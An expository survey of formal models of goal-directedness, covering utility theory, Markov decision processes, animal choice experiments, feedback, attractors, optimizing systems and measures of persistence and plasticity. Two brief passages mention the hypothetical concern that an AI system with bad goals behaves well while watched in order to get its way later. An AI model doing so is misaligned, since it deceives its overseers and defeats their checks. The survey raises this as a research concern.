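# Formal models of goal-directedness in agents with multiple or changing objectives

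## What it means to model an agent as having a goal

Goal-directedness means acting towards an end. Biologists find it in nest-building birds and in the clotting of blood, psychologists in rats that press levers for food, and AI researchers in software that carries out tasks. Formal models of it come mostly from decision theory, reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error) and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are). Many assume one agent with one fixed goal. Animals and people rarely fit this assumption because they have several goals at once, change them, and sometimes do not know what they want.

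In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) held the heads of 15 hungry and thirsty mice in place in front of two spouts, one for water and one for salted liquid food. After a certain odour, the mouse could have either, and its first lick determined which it received. A session ran for hundreds of trials, until the mouse had had enough of both, so its needs changed during the session, much as they do over an ordinary day.

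The mouse's goal might be water at some moments and food at others, or it might have a single goal throughout, which is to lack neither. The researchers compared the licks with three strategies: satisfy one need completely before turning to the other; always serve the greater need, which leads to regular alternation once the two are level; or choose at random. None of them fitted. The mice stayed with one spout for a run of trials and then suddenly switched. When the two needs were about equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90 per cent of the time, and that choice predicted the next lick better than the size of the needs did.

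An observer can learn more by intervening than by only watching. Psychologists rely on two interventions, which *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* uses to define goal-directed behaviour. In contingency degradation, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food starts to receive the same food whether or not it presses. If it then presses less, it had been keeping track of the effect of pressing. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter changes what the result is worth. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* describes how Balleine and Dickinson trained rats to perform two actions for two different foods, then let them eat their fill of one. In a test that delivered no food, the rats preferred the action that had earned the other food. Without food, they could not learn anything new during the test, so their choice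 had to come from what they already knew about each action's result and what that result was now worth to them.

### The formal vocabulary

A state space is the set of all configurations the system under study can be in. A crude state space for the mouse records hunger and thirst, each on a scale from 0 (sated) to 3, which makes 16 states. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. For example, "serve the larger need" is a policy on these 16 states. Modeling the real mice's habits requires a larger state space, because their next lick depends on their last. Adding the last choice to the state doubles the count to 32.

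A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Puterman and Chan (2021), in their textbook chapter, list its components as decision epochs (the moments at which the agent acts), states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Policies are defined separately from these components, as ways of behaving within the model. The agent receives a numerical reward at each step and is usually assumed to maximise the expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

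In a toy version, two reasonable ways to write "be neither hungry nor thirsty" as a reward lead to different optimal behaviour. Suppose that one lick of food lowers hunger by one, one lick of water lowers thirst by one, nothing else changes, and there is no discounting. First, let the reward after each lick be minus the sum of the two needs. From hunger 2 and thirst 1, a mouse collects −2, −1 and 0 whether it eats or drinks first. Every order is equally good, as long as the mouse wastes no licks on a need that is already at zero. Now let the reward be minus the sum of the squares of the needs. Eating first still gives −2, −1 and 0, but drinking first gives −4, −1 and 0, so the mouse does better to serve the larger need first.

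Decision theory starts from comparisons between options. A preference relation specifies, for pairs of options A and B, whether the agent finds A at least as good as B. If the agent also finds B at least as good as A, it is indifferent between them. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive (both defined below), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. The preferences alone determine only the order of the numbers, so 1, 2, 3 represent them as well as 1, 2, 300.

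Lotteries supply the distances. Say a mouse prefers water to food and food to nothing, and give nothing the number 0 and water the number 1. If the mouse is indifferent between food for certain and a ¾ chance of water, food sits three quarters of the way up, at ¾. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this procedure works for every agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

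- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one at least as good as the other. It never simply lacks a ranking.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so bad that a small enough chance of it outweighs everything else.
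- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking as it was.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. The function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so u and 4u + 1 describe the same agent. Models with several uncombined objectives drop the completeness axiom. The mouse's licks alone could not show that its preferences are incomplete, because it has to lick one spout or the other whether or not it ranks them.

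The theorem also bears on the "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal amounts to maximising expected cumulative reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) showed that this requires the four axioms, plus a fifth that allows the agent to compute each reward from its most immediate experience. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which counts the hypothesis as one of its dogmas, points out that writing a goal as a reward therefore rules out goals that the agent cannot compare.

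### Three readings of "has a goal"

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function exists. Their proof doesn't imply that the agent computes this function or has anything in its head that corresponds to it. So people can disagree about what it means to say that the mouse has a goal.

On a behavioural reading, the assertion means that the mouse's behaviour tends to some end. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) start from the biologist C. H. Waddington's claim that most activities of an organism "tend to produce a certain characteristic end result". They want biologists to describe this phenomenon before explaining it, and they object to using "having a goal" interchangeably with "goal-directed" because "having a goal" already contains an explanation. Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets seal an injured vessel, yet they have no receptor for injury.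 They respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein they reliably meet where there is an injury. No one supposes that a platelet has beliefs or desires, but its activity can still go wrong, as when a clot blocks an artery. Hill and colleagues consider this possibility of error central to goal-directedness. The oldest formal account, in which feedback steers a system back towards its target, is also behavioural.

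A predictive reading requires more than a tendency. Supposing that a system has the goal must help an observer predict what it will do. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops it into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Roughly, an agent is directed at a utility function to the extent that assuming it optimises that function predicts its decisions better than chance. Since several goals may predict the same decisions, two observers can ascribe different goals and both be right. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) infers that goal-directedness is not an objective property, only a measure of fit between a system and somebody's model of it. That goes a little far. The observer has to choose the model and the candidate utility functions,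 but given those choices, the score is a fact about the system.

On the representational reading, the mouse has water as a goal if something inside it represents water and steers it there. Richman and colleagues recorded from neurons across the brain and found that about 20 per cent of them carried information about the next choice in the second before the odour arrived, when the mouse could not know whether a reward was coming. This is good evidence for a persistent inner state, but it is harder to establish that the state represents water, since each substance had its own spout and the same activity might encode a direction to lick. For language-model agents, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of internal activations, partly because a system with bad goals could behave well whenever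 that was useful to it.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals sit inside systems in a readable form. They suggest that a mouse searching for cheese may be aware only of searching for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a second classifier, given the raw weights, could not tell better than chance which task a network had learned. This result is too narrow to establish their conclusion. They looked only at the weights of small linear classifiers, whereas Richman and colleagues did find something when they looked at activity during a choice.

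Psychologists rely on the devalued-food experiment because it is a behavioural test that supports the representational reading. It also distinguishes goals from habits. In a habit, a stimulus triggers a response that past reinforcement has strengthened (Burton and Balleine, *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, 2022). An animal can satisfy the behavioural reading by repeatedly reaching food out of habit, without any representation of the food guiding its movement.

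### Several goals, a changing goal, an uncertain goal

These are easy to run together, because all of them can show up as behaviour that goes now one way and now another.

The mouse between the food and water spouts has two goals at once, and each lick can serve only one of them. A model of the mouse needs one function for food, another for water, and a rule for how they share control of its behavior.

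Modelling a changing goal requires a utility function that changes over time. Richman and colleagues came close to producing such a change when they used light to switch on thirst neurons in sated mice. Mice that had been ignoring the odour often began to choose water, and kept doing so for at least ten seconds after the light went off. But if thirst is treated as part of the state, and the utility function favours low thirst, then the light changed the mouse's state and not its goal. The data fit both descriptions, and the same choice between descriptions arises for nearly every agent whose objectives seem to change.

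An agent with an uncertain goal has one utility function but does not know what it is. Burton and Balleine describe rats that learned, while hungry, to perform one action for food pellets and another for sucrose solution. When the experimenters made them thirsty instead, the rats did not work harder for the sucrose until they had drunk some while thirsty. One can model these rats as unsure what sucrose is worth to them when thirsty, though rats that confidently relied on an outdated value would behave the same way in this experiment.

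The amount the rat would give up for a taste would distinguish these cases. Suppose sucrose is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and pellets are certain to be worth 0.6. A rat that must choose at once takes the pellets and gets 0.6. A rat that may taste first can expect ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8, so the taste is worth 0.2 to it. The taste is worth nothing to a rat that is sure of its outdated value, or to one that has several goals and knows exactly how much each matters.

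### Tests for a definition

A 2021 literature review motivated by AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) derived five tests for definitions of goal-directedness from intuitions that recur in earlier work. A good definition might fail one of these tests if there is a reason to reject the intuition behind it.

One question is what counts as a goal. The set of all utility functions is too large, because every behaviour maximises some function, such as the one that assigns 1 to the exact history that occurred and 0 to every other. By that standard, a stone has a goal as much as a mouse does. One could restrict the set to simple functions, or to goals expressed in the agent's own concepts. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat this as a choice between languages, and ask whether each language can capture the behaviours of interest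 and whether two different expressions capture the same one. Rajcic and Søgaard worry about how finely goals can be distinguished. A mouse that crosses a maze to some cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Experiments can narrow down the possibilities, though not to a single goal. For example, if a rat that is full of one food still works for another, it was not simply after something to eat.

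A definition should also imply that the more goal-directed a system is, the more a goal improves on a mechanical explanation of its behavior. From one lick to the next, "repeat the last choice" explains the mouse's behavior better than hunger and thirst do. Over a whole session, though, these needs explain a good deal, since the probability of choosing water rose steadily with thirst relative to hunger.

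Generalisation is the least disputed of the five. An agent with a goal should adapt when its circumstances change. Of the two laboratory interventions, contingency degradation corresponds to changing an MDP's transition probabilities, and devaluation corresponds to changing its reward. A policy that stays the same under both interventions looks like a habit.

Alignment researchers tend to hold that goal-directed systems care about long-term consequences, and that the more goal-directed a system is, the longer its time horizon should be. Dennett and the psychologists don't require a long horizon. An agent with γ = 0, which considers only the next reward, can still choose the best means to it. A long horizon seems more relevant to the dangers that alignment researchers have in mind, such as a system that behaves well now to get its way later, than to the idea of a goal.

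A bad chess player can want to win as much as a good one, so a definition should require only enough ability for the goal to show in the agent's behaviour, though pursuing the goal efficiently should count in favour of attributing it to the agent. MacDermott and colleagues designed MEG to apply at every level of competence. A mouse that must go left or right to reach cheese scores 0.69 if it always chooses the correct direction and 0.19 if it does so 80 per cent of the time. The score depends only on the mouse's behaviour, so a clumsy mouse that tries hard and a skilful one that hardly tries can get the same score.

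*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by measuring an agent against its own abilities:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its capabilities − random performance)

Suppose random stacking yields a tower of 2 blocks, an agent with poor measuring skills could manage 6, and a perfect builder would reach 10. If the agent builds 6, its goal-directedness is 1, even though its tower is far from the best possible. If it builds 4, its goal-directedness is ½. Someone has to estimate the agent's capabilities before calculating this score, and a score above 1 is a sign that the estimate was wrong. Neither measure helps when the agent can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard observe that in a maze with no cheese, an agent looking for cheese can't be distinguished from one wandering at random.

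## Goals as target states

The oldest formal model treats a goal as a region of the state space and goal-seeking as movement towards that region. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) used this model to class a homing torpedo and a hunting cat together, because signals from the target correct the course of both.

### Steering by error

They wanted to study purpose from the outside, looking only at what goes into an object and what comes out. Behaviour, for them, is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and they sorted it by four distinctions:

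- Active or passive. In active behaviour the object supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone does not, and neither does a soaring bird, which only makes use of energy in the air around it.
- Purposeful or random. Purposeful behaviour is open to interpretation as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event.
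- With or without feedback. With feedback, signals from the goal modify the movement while it is under way. A snake's strike at a frog has a purpose, but it is over before the snake's eyes could correct it.
- Predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba merely follows the source that attracts it. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be.

A machine can be useful without being purposeful. A clock serves its designer's purpose, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but it can also be fired without one. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because pursuing the target is part of how it works.

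The feedback has to be negative, meaning that it reduces the error, the difference between the present state and the final one. But too large a correction can increase the error instead. In a simplified version, a machine makes a correction of k times its error at each step, so an error of e becomes (1 − k)e. Starting from an error of 8, k = 0.5 gives 4, 2, 1 and so on. With k = 1.5, the machine overshoots each time but still settles, with errors of −4, 2 and −1. With k = 2.5, the errors are −12, 18 and −27, and the machine gets further from its goal at each step. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. These patients show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when one lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

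The cat is a more complicated case because it steers by a predicted state. Running straight at the mouse would close the distance fastest at first, but running to the point where their paths will meet catches the mouse sooner. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction because the thrower has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target. The researchers suspected that the nervous systems of rats and dogs could not manage third- or fourth-order prediction.

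"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and acknowledges that this definition is vague. Feedback makes the definition more precise, and an observer can test for it without opening the machine. For example, a homing torpedo turns if its target moves after launch, whereas a shell fired from a gun does not.

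### Persistence and plasticity

After the war, some philosophers tried to describe the behaviour that such mechanisms produce. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace two ideas through this work. Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must be able to modify its behaviour with respect to its target. Richard Braithwaite proposed in 1953 that the mark of such a system is plasticity, the ability to reach the goal under a variety of circumstances. A torpedo is plastic if it finds the ship whether it starts from the south or the west, and persistent if it returns to its course after a disturbance, such as a pod of whales whose sounds draw it away.

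Nagel (1977), in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, built his account on both properties. According to Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, he arrived at it by rejecting two alternatives. One ties goals to intentions, and Nagel objected that a tadpole develops into a frog without intending anything. The other came from the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a process is goal-directed if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint. For Mayr, negative feedback only makes the process more precise. Nagel replied that the knee reflex follows a program but has no goal, and that people recognise goal-directed processes without ever seeing a program. The first reply is stronger. Okasha rightly finds the second weak, since how people recognise a thing may differ from what makes it that thing.

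In Nagel's own view, a system is goal-directed because its parts are organised so that when one changes, others change to compensate. His standard example is the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent. In a torpedo that steers by sound, a movement of the target ship changes the angle at which the sound arrives, and this sets off the adjustments that turn the rudder. Nagel borrowed a further condition from Sommerhoff to exclude processes that follow from simple physical law, such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl.

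Persistence and plasticity overlap more than their names suggest. Once the whales that drew a torpedo off course have gone, the torpedo is simply in a new place. If its next move depends only on its present state, a torpedo that can find the ship from anywhere (plasticity) can also recover from any push (persistence). Plasticity no longer guarantees persistence when the disturbance changes the torpedo itself, for example by bending its rudder, because a torpedo that could have found the ship from every starting point might now fail.

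### Attractors

Dynamical systems theory makes these ideas exact. A dynamical system is a state space with a rule that takes each state to the next. An attractor is a set of states that the system moves towards from all nearby states and then stays in. Its basin of attraction is the set of all states from which the system ends up in the attractor. If the goal is an attractor, plasticity means having a large basin, and the system persists through every disturbance that leaves it inside the basin.

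In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen says that an attractor can be a goal only if it is far from equilibrium, roughly meaning that the system needs a continuing supply of energy or matter to remain there. *Goal-directedness*, which he wrote with Cliff Joslyn for Principia Cybernetica Web, explains that a system returns to a stable equilibrium without doing any work, whereas a goal-directed system has to act to reach its goal and stay there. A house in winter drifts towards the outside temperature and stays at 20 degrees only because the thermostat keeps turning on the heating. The 1943 requirement that active behaviour draw on the object's own energy served a similar purpose.

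The target can be a range of states, and it can move. Human body temperature, for example, has an acceptable range of about 35 to 40 degrees. A missile chasing an aircraft has to hold its distance from the aircraft constant, which requires continual movement. Heylighen and Joslyn also allow a goal to be a gradient that ranks every state against every other, which is close to a utility function.

*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) applied the attractor model to Lenia, a computer simulation in which every cell of a grid holds a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly updates it from the numbers around it. Some patterns in Lenia hold together and glide across the grid. The researchers tested four of them by making parts of the grid invisible, so that cells there dropped out of the calculation. Three tended to turn away from the blind regions or skirt them, although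 nothing in the update rule was designed to make them do so, while the fourth died on contact with the regions.

Cool and colleagues placed a small blind patch at each point of each pattern's body and measured whether its shape returned to its normal range of variation. The shape often recovered, but the pattern then travelled in a different direction. All headings belong to the same attractor, so the system restores the shape but not the original heading. Large turns happened only after long recoveries in which the shape became badly distorted, close to the edge of the basin. They consider preserving shape the more fundamental goal, which fits their data but depends on their choice of target. If they had chosen "travelling north-east", the same runs would have shown little persistence. Heylighen's extra condition is also hard to apply here, because Lenia's rule contains nothing that corresponds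 to energy.

Survival is an obvious candidate for the target state of a living thing. *Goal-directedness* describes survival as an organism's primary goal, with keeping warm and finding food as subsidiary ones, whereas a thermostat's goal comes from its designer. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly describes remaining viable as the most basic biological goal. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) defines perturbations, actions and goals for networks of chemical reactions, to show how goal-directed systems could have arisen without a designer.

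### Optimizing systems

AI alignment researchers have their own version of the attractor model. A 2020 essay defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve from a broad basin of attraction into a smaller target set, even when perturbed along the way. The system includes everything involved, so for a house under construction it contains the builders as well as the bricks. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back, and the house still ends up matching the plan. Billiard balls in motion also come to rest, but moving one of them changes where they stop, so they have no target state to return to.

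The essay's main example is a program that calculates the square root of 2 by gradient descent, which means repeatedly moving an estimate downhill on a function whose lowest point is the answer. The function is (x² − 2)², and its slope at x is 4x(x² − 2). If each step subtracts 0.05 times the slope, a first estimate of 1 becomes 1.2, then 1.334, then 1.393. If someone then overwrites the estimate with 2, where the slope is 16, the next estimate is 2 − 0.05 × 16 = 1.2, and the program goes through 1.334 and 1.393 again to 1.410, 1.413 and 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a variable mid-calculation.

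The essay makes the basin too large by including every number the computer can store. The function has another lowest point at −√2, and the program goes there if someone overwrites the estimate with −1. Overwriting it with 4 leads to −7.2, then about 65, and the estimates grow without limit. With this step size, every number between 0 and √7 (about 2.65) does lead to √2.

Optimizing systems differ in robustness, duality and retargetability. Robustness is how many features of a system one can disturb, and how far, before it no longer reaches the target. The program tolerates changes to its estimate but not to most of its code. Duality is how far one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. In the program, these are the code and the estimate. A tree grows towards its full size and can sprout again from a stump, but one can't divide it into a part that causes the growth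 and a part that grows.

A system is retargetable if a very small physical change gives it a different target and leaves it equally good at reaching it. Replacing the 2 in the program's formula with a 3 makes the program converge on √3. A thermostat has a dial for this purpose, and a sensor that reads two degrees too low has the same effect as turning the dial up by two. A ball rolling into a valley is not retargetable, because someone would have to reshape the valley to change where the ball ends up. The tree falls in between, since giving it leaves of another shape would require editing the DNA in all of its cells.

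Retargetability partly conflicts with robustness, because a system can't both resist a change and take a new target from it. If the state space includes the code of the program that computes √2, changing the 2 to a 3 moves the system from the basin of √2 to the basin of √3. Relative to the old target, a change in an agent's goal looks just like a disturbance from which the agent never recovers.

Robustness comes in degrees. A ball in a valley passes the essay's test, but only weakly, because any barrier will stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can overcome the barrier too, but a single wrong bit in the robot's memory can now make it fail.

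### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea turned the two properties into numbers that an observer can calculate from recorded movements. They define persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here N is the number of moves, G is the number of "good" moves, which bring the agent closer to the goal, and R is the probability that a random move is good. Persistence has the same form as the ratio for language models' goal-directedness, except that its benchmark is a perfect agent. An agent that makes 70 good moves in 100 on an open line, where R = 0.5, has a persistence of (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Persistence is 0 for random movement and 1 for a straight run to the goal.

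R depends on the agent's surroundings. At the edge of a grid, where an agent has three possible moves and only one brings it closer to the goal, R is ⅓, and the same 70 good moves would give a persistence of 0.55. In a corner where every move brings the agent closer, R is 1 and persistence is undefined, because even a random agent would always make a good move.

Plasticity is

Q = 1/S

S is the slope of the best-fitting line when the length of the path to the goal is plotted against the starting distance. Lee and McShea group runs by starting distance and use each group's median path length, so that a few very long journeys do not dominate. If starting distances of 10, 20 and 30 lead to median paths of 14, 28 and 42, then S is 1.4 and Q is about 0.71. A perfectly direct agent has S = 1 and Q = 1. Lee and McShea require the line to pass through the origin. Otherwise, an agent that wasted the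 same 50 steps on every journey could get a perfect score.

The two measures coincide in the simplest case, where all moves are the same size and along a line. If 70 of 100 moves are good, the agent gains 40 steps on the goal. It needs 2.5 steps on average for each unit of starting distance, so Q, calculated from averages, is 0.4, the same as P. The measures differ when moves vary in size. Lee and McShea imagine a man who always has the goal in mind but zigzags towards it, gaining little with each move, so he has high persistence and low plasticity. They also imagine a woman who mostly shuffles at random but occasionally strides straight towards the goal, which gives her low persistence and high plasticity.

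Lee and McShea's first demonstration used recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of a chemical that attracts it rose steadily towards one end. The bacteria alternate between swimming straight and tumbling into a random new direction, and they swim straight for longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position every half second and divided the channel into 11 bands. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves were good, or 52.3 per cent, which gives a persistence of 0.045. Most bands gave about 0.04. The bands at the two ends gave roughly 0 and 0.16, probably because of how the researchers had filtered the recordings.

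To assess plasticity, Lee and McShea drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel and measured the paths of the bacteria that reached it. One line gave S = 1.401 and Q = 0.714, and another, where the chemical was more concentrated, gave S = 1.994 and Q = 0.502. These Q values are surprisingly high for bacteria that move the right way only 52 times in 100. With equal steps, a persistence of 0.04 would imply a plasticity of about 0.04. Longer moves up the gradient might explain some of the difference, but the analysis also left out every bacterium that did not reach the line during the recording, and those that wander most are the most likely to be missing. Lee and McShea acknowledge the omission but see no reason to expect a systematic bias. That seems optimistic, and the omission weakens the experiment as evidence for their claim that persistence and plasticity are partly independent.

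In the second demonstration, one person used one finger to search for a heat source hidden under a metal plate. The plate had a grid of 17 by 9 points about 2.5 centimetres apart, and the finger started at the centre and moved along the lines. Over 40 runs, with the source in different places, the person first noticed the heat an average of 3.9 units from the source. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at distances of up to 12 units and was significantly higher where the person could feel the heat. Further out it was still above chance, probably because someone who can see the edge of the plate sensibly turns back to search the unexplored part, even without feeling any heat.

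The slope for plasticity was 5.673, so Q was 0.176. Q was low partly because starting distance was measured in a straight line but path length was measured in steps along the grid. A source one step across and one step up is 1.41 units away and takes at least two steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher could not always score 1.

On these figures, the person was more persistent and less plastic than the bacteria, but Lee and McShea decline to rank the two species. They compare goal-directedness to biological fitness, which depends on both the organism and its environment, and the two experiments differed in both. A fair comparison would need tasks that are alike in the ways that matter to each species. Swapping the tasks would not help, because a person immersed in the bacteria's chemical gradient would be worried about drowning.

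Lee and McShea's measures assume a single goal that lies outside the agent, attracts it and stays more or less where it is. The observer has to know where the goal is and what else affects the agent's movement. Neither the agent's responses nor its surroundings may change during the experiment. Lee and McShea say the measures do not apply to a rabbit running from a fox and would be difficult to use on a person's private desires. For a bacterium that seeks both food and light, the observer must choose one goal and correct for the influence of the other.

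The thirsty and hungry mice show why this correction matters. Suppose a mouse licks the food spout 50 times and the water spout 50 times. If each lick at the food spout counts as a good move towards food, and R = 0.5, the mouse's persistence towards food is 0. Its persistence towards water is also 0, and a mouse that licks at random would have the same values.

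## Where distance to a target fails

Scores for persistence and plasticity can be too high as well as too low. A marble dropped into a bowl of honey slides to the lowest point without overshooting. Every move brings it closer, and its path along the bowl is exactly as long as its starting distance, so its persistence and plasticity are both 1. By comparison, the *E. coli* in the narrow channel had a persistence of about 0.04.

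Lee and McShea apply their measures only to systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they do not intend a high score to prove that something has a goal. But anyone who defines a goal as a target state needs a reason for counting or not counting the marble as goal-directed.

### Marbles and pendulums

A pendulum slowed by friction comes to rest at its lowest point from any starting position, and does so again after a gust of wind. Nearly everything that settles down behaves this way. Defining goal-directedness by distance to a target would include these systems, which Bedau calls the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992). Nagel admitted that the concept would be superfluous if it covered all such systems. Bedau adds that the definition would assign the wrong goal to a defective system. For example, a faulty thermostat that reliably holds a house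 at 12 degrees would have 12 degrees as its goal.

Counting a system as goal-directed only if people take an interest in it doesn't help either. Undiscovered organisms presumably have goals, and a marble doesn't gain a goal when someone cares where it ends up.

Nagel's solution was the condition he had borrowed from Sommerhoff. The variables that govern the system must be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. He did not make clear which variables he meant. Bedau works through the possible readings, along with some conditions that a defender might add:

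- At least two independent variables govern the system. A pendulum on a rubber band passes if the band stretches with the temperature, because the temperature does not depend on gravity.
- At least two independent forces restore the goal state. With a steel bob and a magnet underneath, gravity and magnetism both pull the pendulum back.
- The restoring forces are independent but coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the system that keeps the blood's water content at 90 per cent. The kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.
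- The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces. No working goal-directed system meets this condition, because compensating for a disturbance means matching it.
- The two are independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. Nagel's example was the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. When it is disconnected, its arms can spread to any angle at any engine speed. But if someone smashes the bowl, the marble stops returning to the bottom too.
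- The causal link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct. Bedau hangs one pendulum from another, powers the magnet from a distant waterfall and lets the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge control the temperature of the rubber band. It is still a pendulum.

The last example is less convincing than the others. The waterfall and the traffic complicate the background, but the pull on the bob still depends directly on where the bob is, whereas a thermostat makes its correction through a sensor and a switch. Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), describes a similar requirement, that goal-directed systems must contain a negative feedback mechanism with something like a detector, which marbles and pendulums lack. This requirement seems to be the best purely mechanical answer to Bedau, though it has trouble accounting for goals that do not exist.

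Bedau concludes that the missing ingredient is value. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance with an organ built like a marble in a bowl, and people who use a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble moves as before, but its movement now benefits something, and it has become part of a goal-directed system. He denies that the complexity of the animal or the person explains the change, since a solar system is also complex and a marble inside it gains no goal. In his sense, a thing can benefit only if it has interests of its own that do not depend on what anyone else values. Water is therefore good for a plant but not for the vortex in a draining bath, even though the vortex needs water to continue.

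The two examples don't isolate value, because the animal and the person already have goals before the marble joins them. The solar system rules out complexity as the explanation, but not membership of a goal-directed system. Benefit is not sufficient for goal-directedness, since a stream that runs downhill may water a farmer's field. Bedau allows for such cases, so he needs value to play the right role, but he doesn't specify that role. Benefit doesn't seem necessary either. Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a weapon that, contrary to its designer's intentions, was organised to kill innocent victims. It could pursue them persistently without benefiting anyone.

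Heylighen relies on energy rather than on Bedau's criterion of value. He requires the attractor to be far from equilibrium, which excludes the resting marble and the damped pendulum. But the vortex in the bath also depends on a steady supply of energy, and it forms again after someone stirs the water, so it seems to qualify. *A Matter of Time* adds that a goal-directed system tends to maintain or recover the conditions for its own survival. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) also requires the system to acquire reliable information about its environment and use it for control, which the vortex does not do. However, a homing torpedo destroys itself when it reaches its goal, so an account based on self-maintenance can't cover both the torpedo and the cat. The energy requirement would also exclude the Lenia patterns of Cool and colleagues, who suggest placing marbles, Lenia patterns and living things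 on one spectrum according to how complex their attractors are.

One can also count the marble as goal-directed to a very small degree. The definition of an optimizing system already treats a ball in a valley this way. *Defining optimization* accepts that attractors in general are optimizers and reserves the more interesting class for agents. Tugby sees no obvious reason not to count a marble as a lesser case of goal-directedness than a homing missile.

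This is the most workable answer for measurement, provided that "degree" means the range of disturbances a system can overcome. Efficiency is the wrong scale, because the marble in honey takes the best possible path, yet a matchstick glued across the bowl would stop it. A missile can steer around obstacles and follow a moving target. Bedau would reply that the two differ in kind, but the weapon and the stream are problems for his own account of that difference.

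### Goals that do not exist or cannot be reached

Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that people can seek the philosopher's stone or the Holy Grail, neither of which can provide feedback because neither exists. Lee and McShea recount a related objection that Douglas Ehring raised against Nagel in 1984. Nagel required that a system be able to find the combination of adjustments that achieves its goal, so on his account nobody could pursue an impossible goal. In a state-space model, the Grail's target set is empty. A dog pawing at the door of a locked cave has a target that exists, but the dog is outside the target's basin of attraction.

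*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) discusses another of Scheffler's animal examples, a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its behaviour fits both the goal of catching a mouse and the goal of catching a bird. If the cat never reaches either goal, a theory based only on behaviour cannot determine which one it has.

A natural repair is to ask what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. This does not work as a definition:

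- Suppose that the owner would have put down some salmon at the moment the mouse came out, and the cat would have gone for the salmon. The cat was still waiting for a mouse.
- If a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have pursued that. It was not crouching there for cream.
- Ehring described a bird of prey that systematically misses slightly, so that it wounds its prey and rarely kills. What it would do in other circumstances suggests that it aims to wound.

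Adding "provided that nothing interferes" doesn't help if interference means whatever prevents the cat from catching the mouse, because the definition then amounts to saying that the cat would catch the mouse unless it didn't. Adding "provided that its goal stays the same" uses the word that needs defining. Tugby compares these problems with the failure of similar definitions of fragility and solubility, and suggests that goal-directedness may be a real property that cannot be reduced to behaviour. On this view, what the cat would do follows from its goal, not the other way round.

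That may be right about what a goal is, but it does not help an observer find out which goal the cat has. The hypothetical cases are more useful as evidence than as definitions. The cream case is misleading because the cream is a new attraction. An observer could instead remove the cat's reason for crouching by blocking the hole while the cat watches. If the cat leaves, it was probably waiting for whatever might come out. This is a version of contingency degradation, the test in which food arrives whether or not a rat presses the lever.

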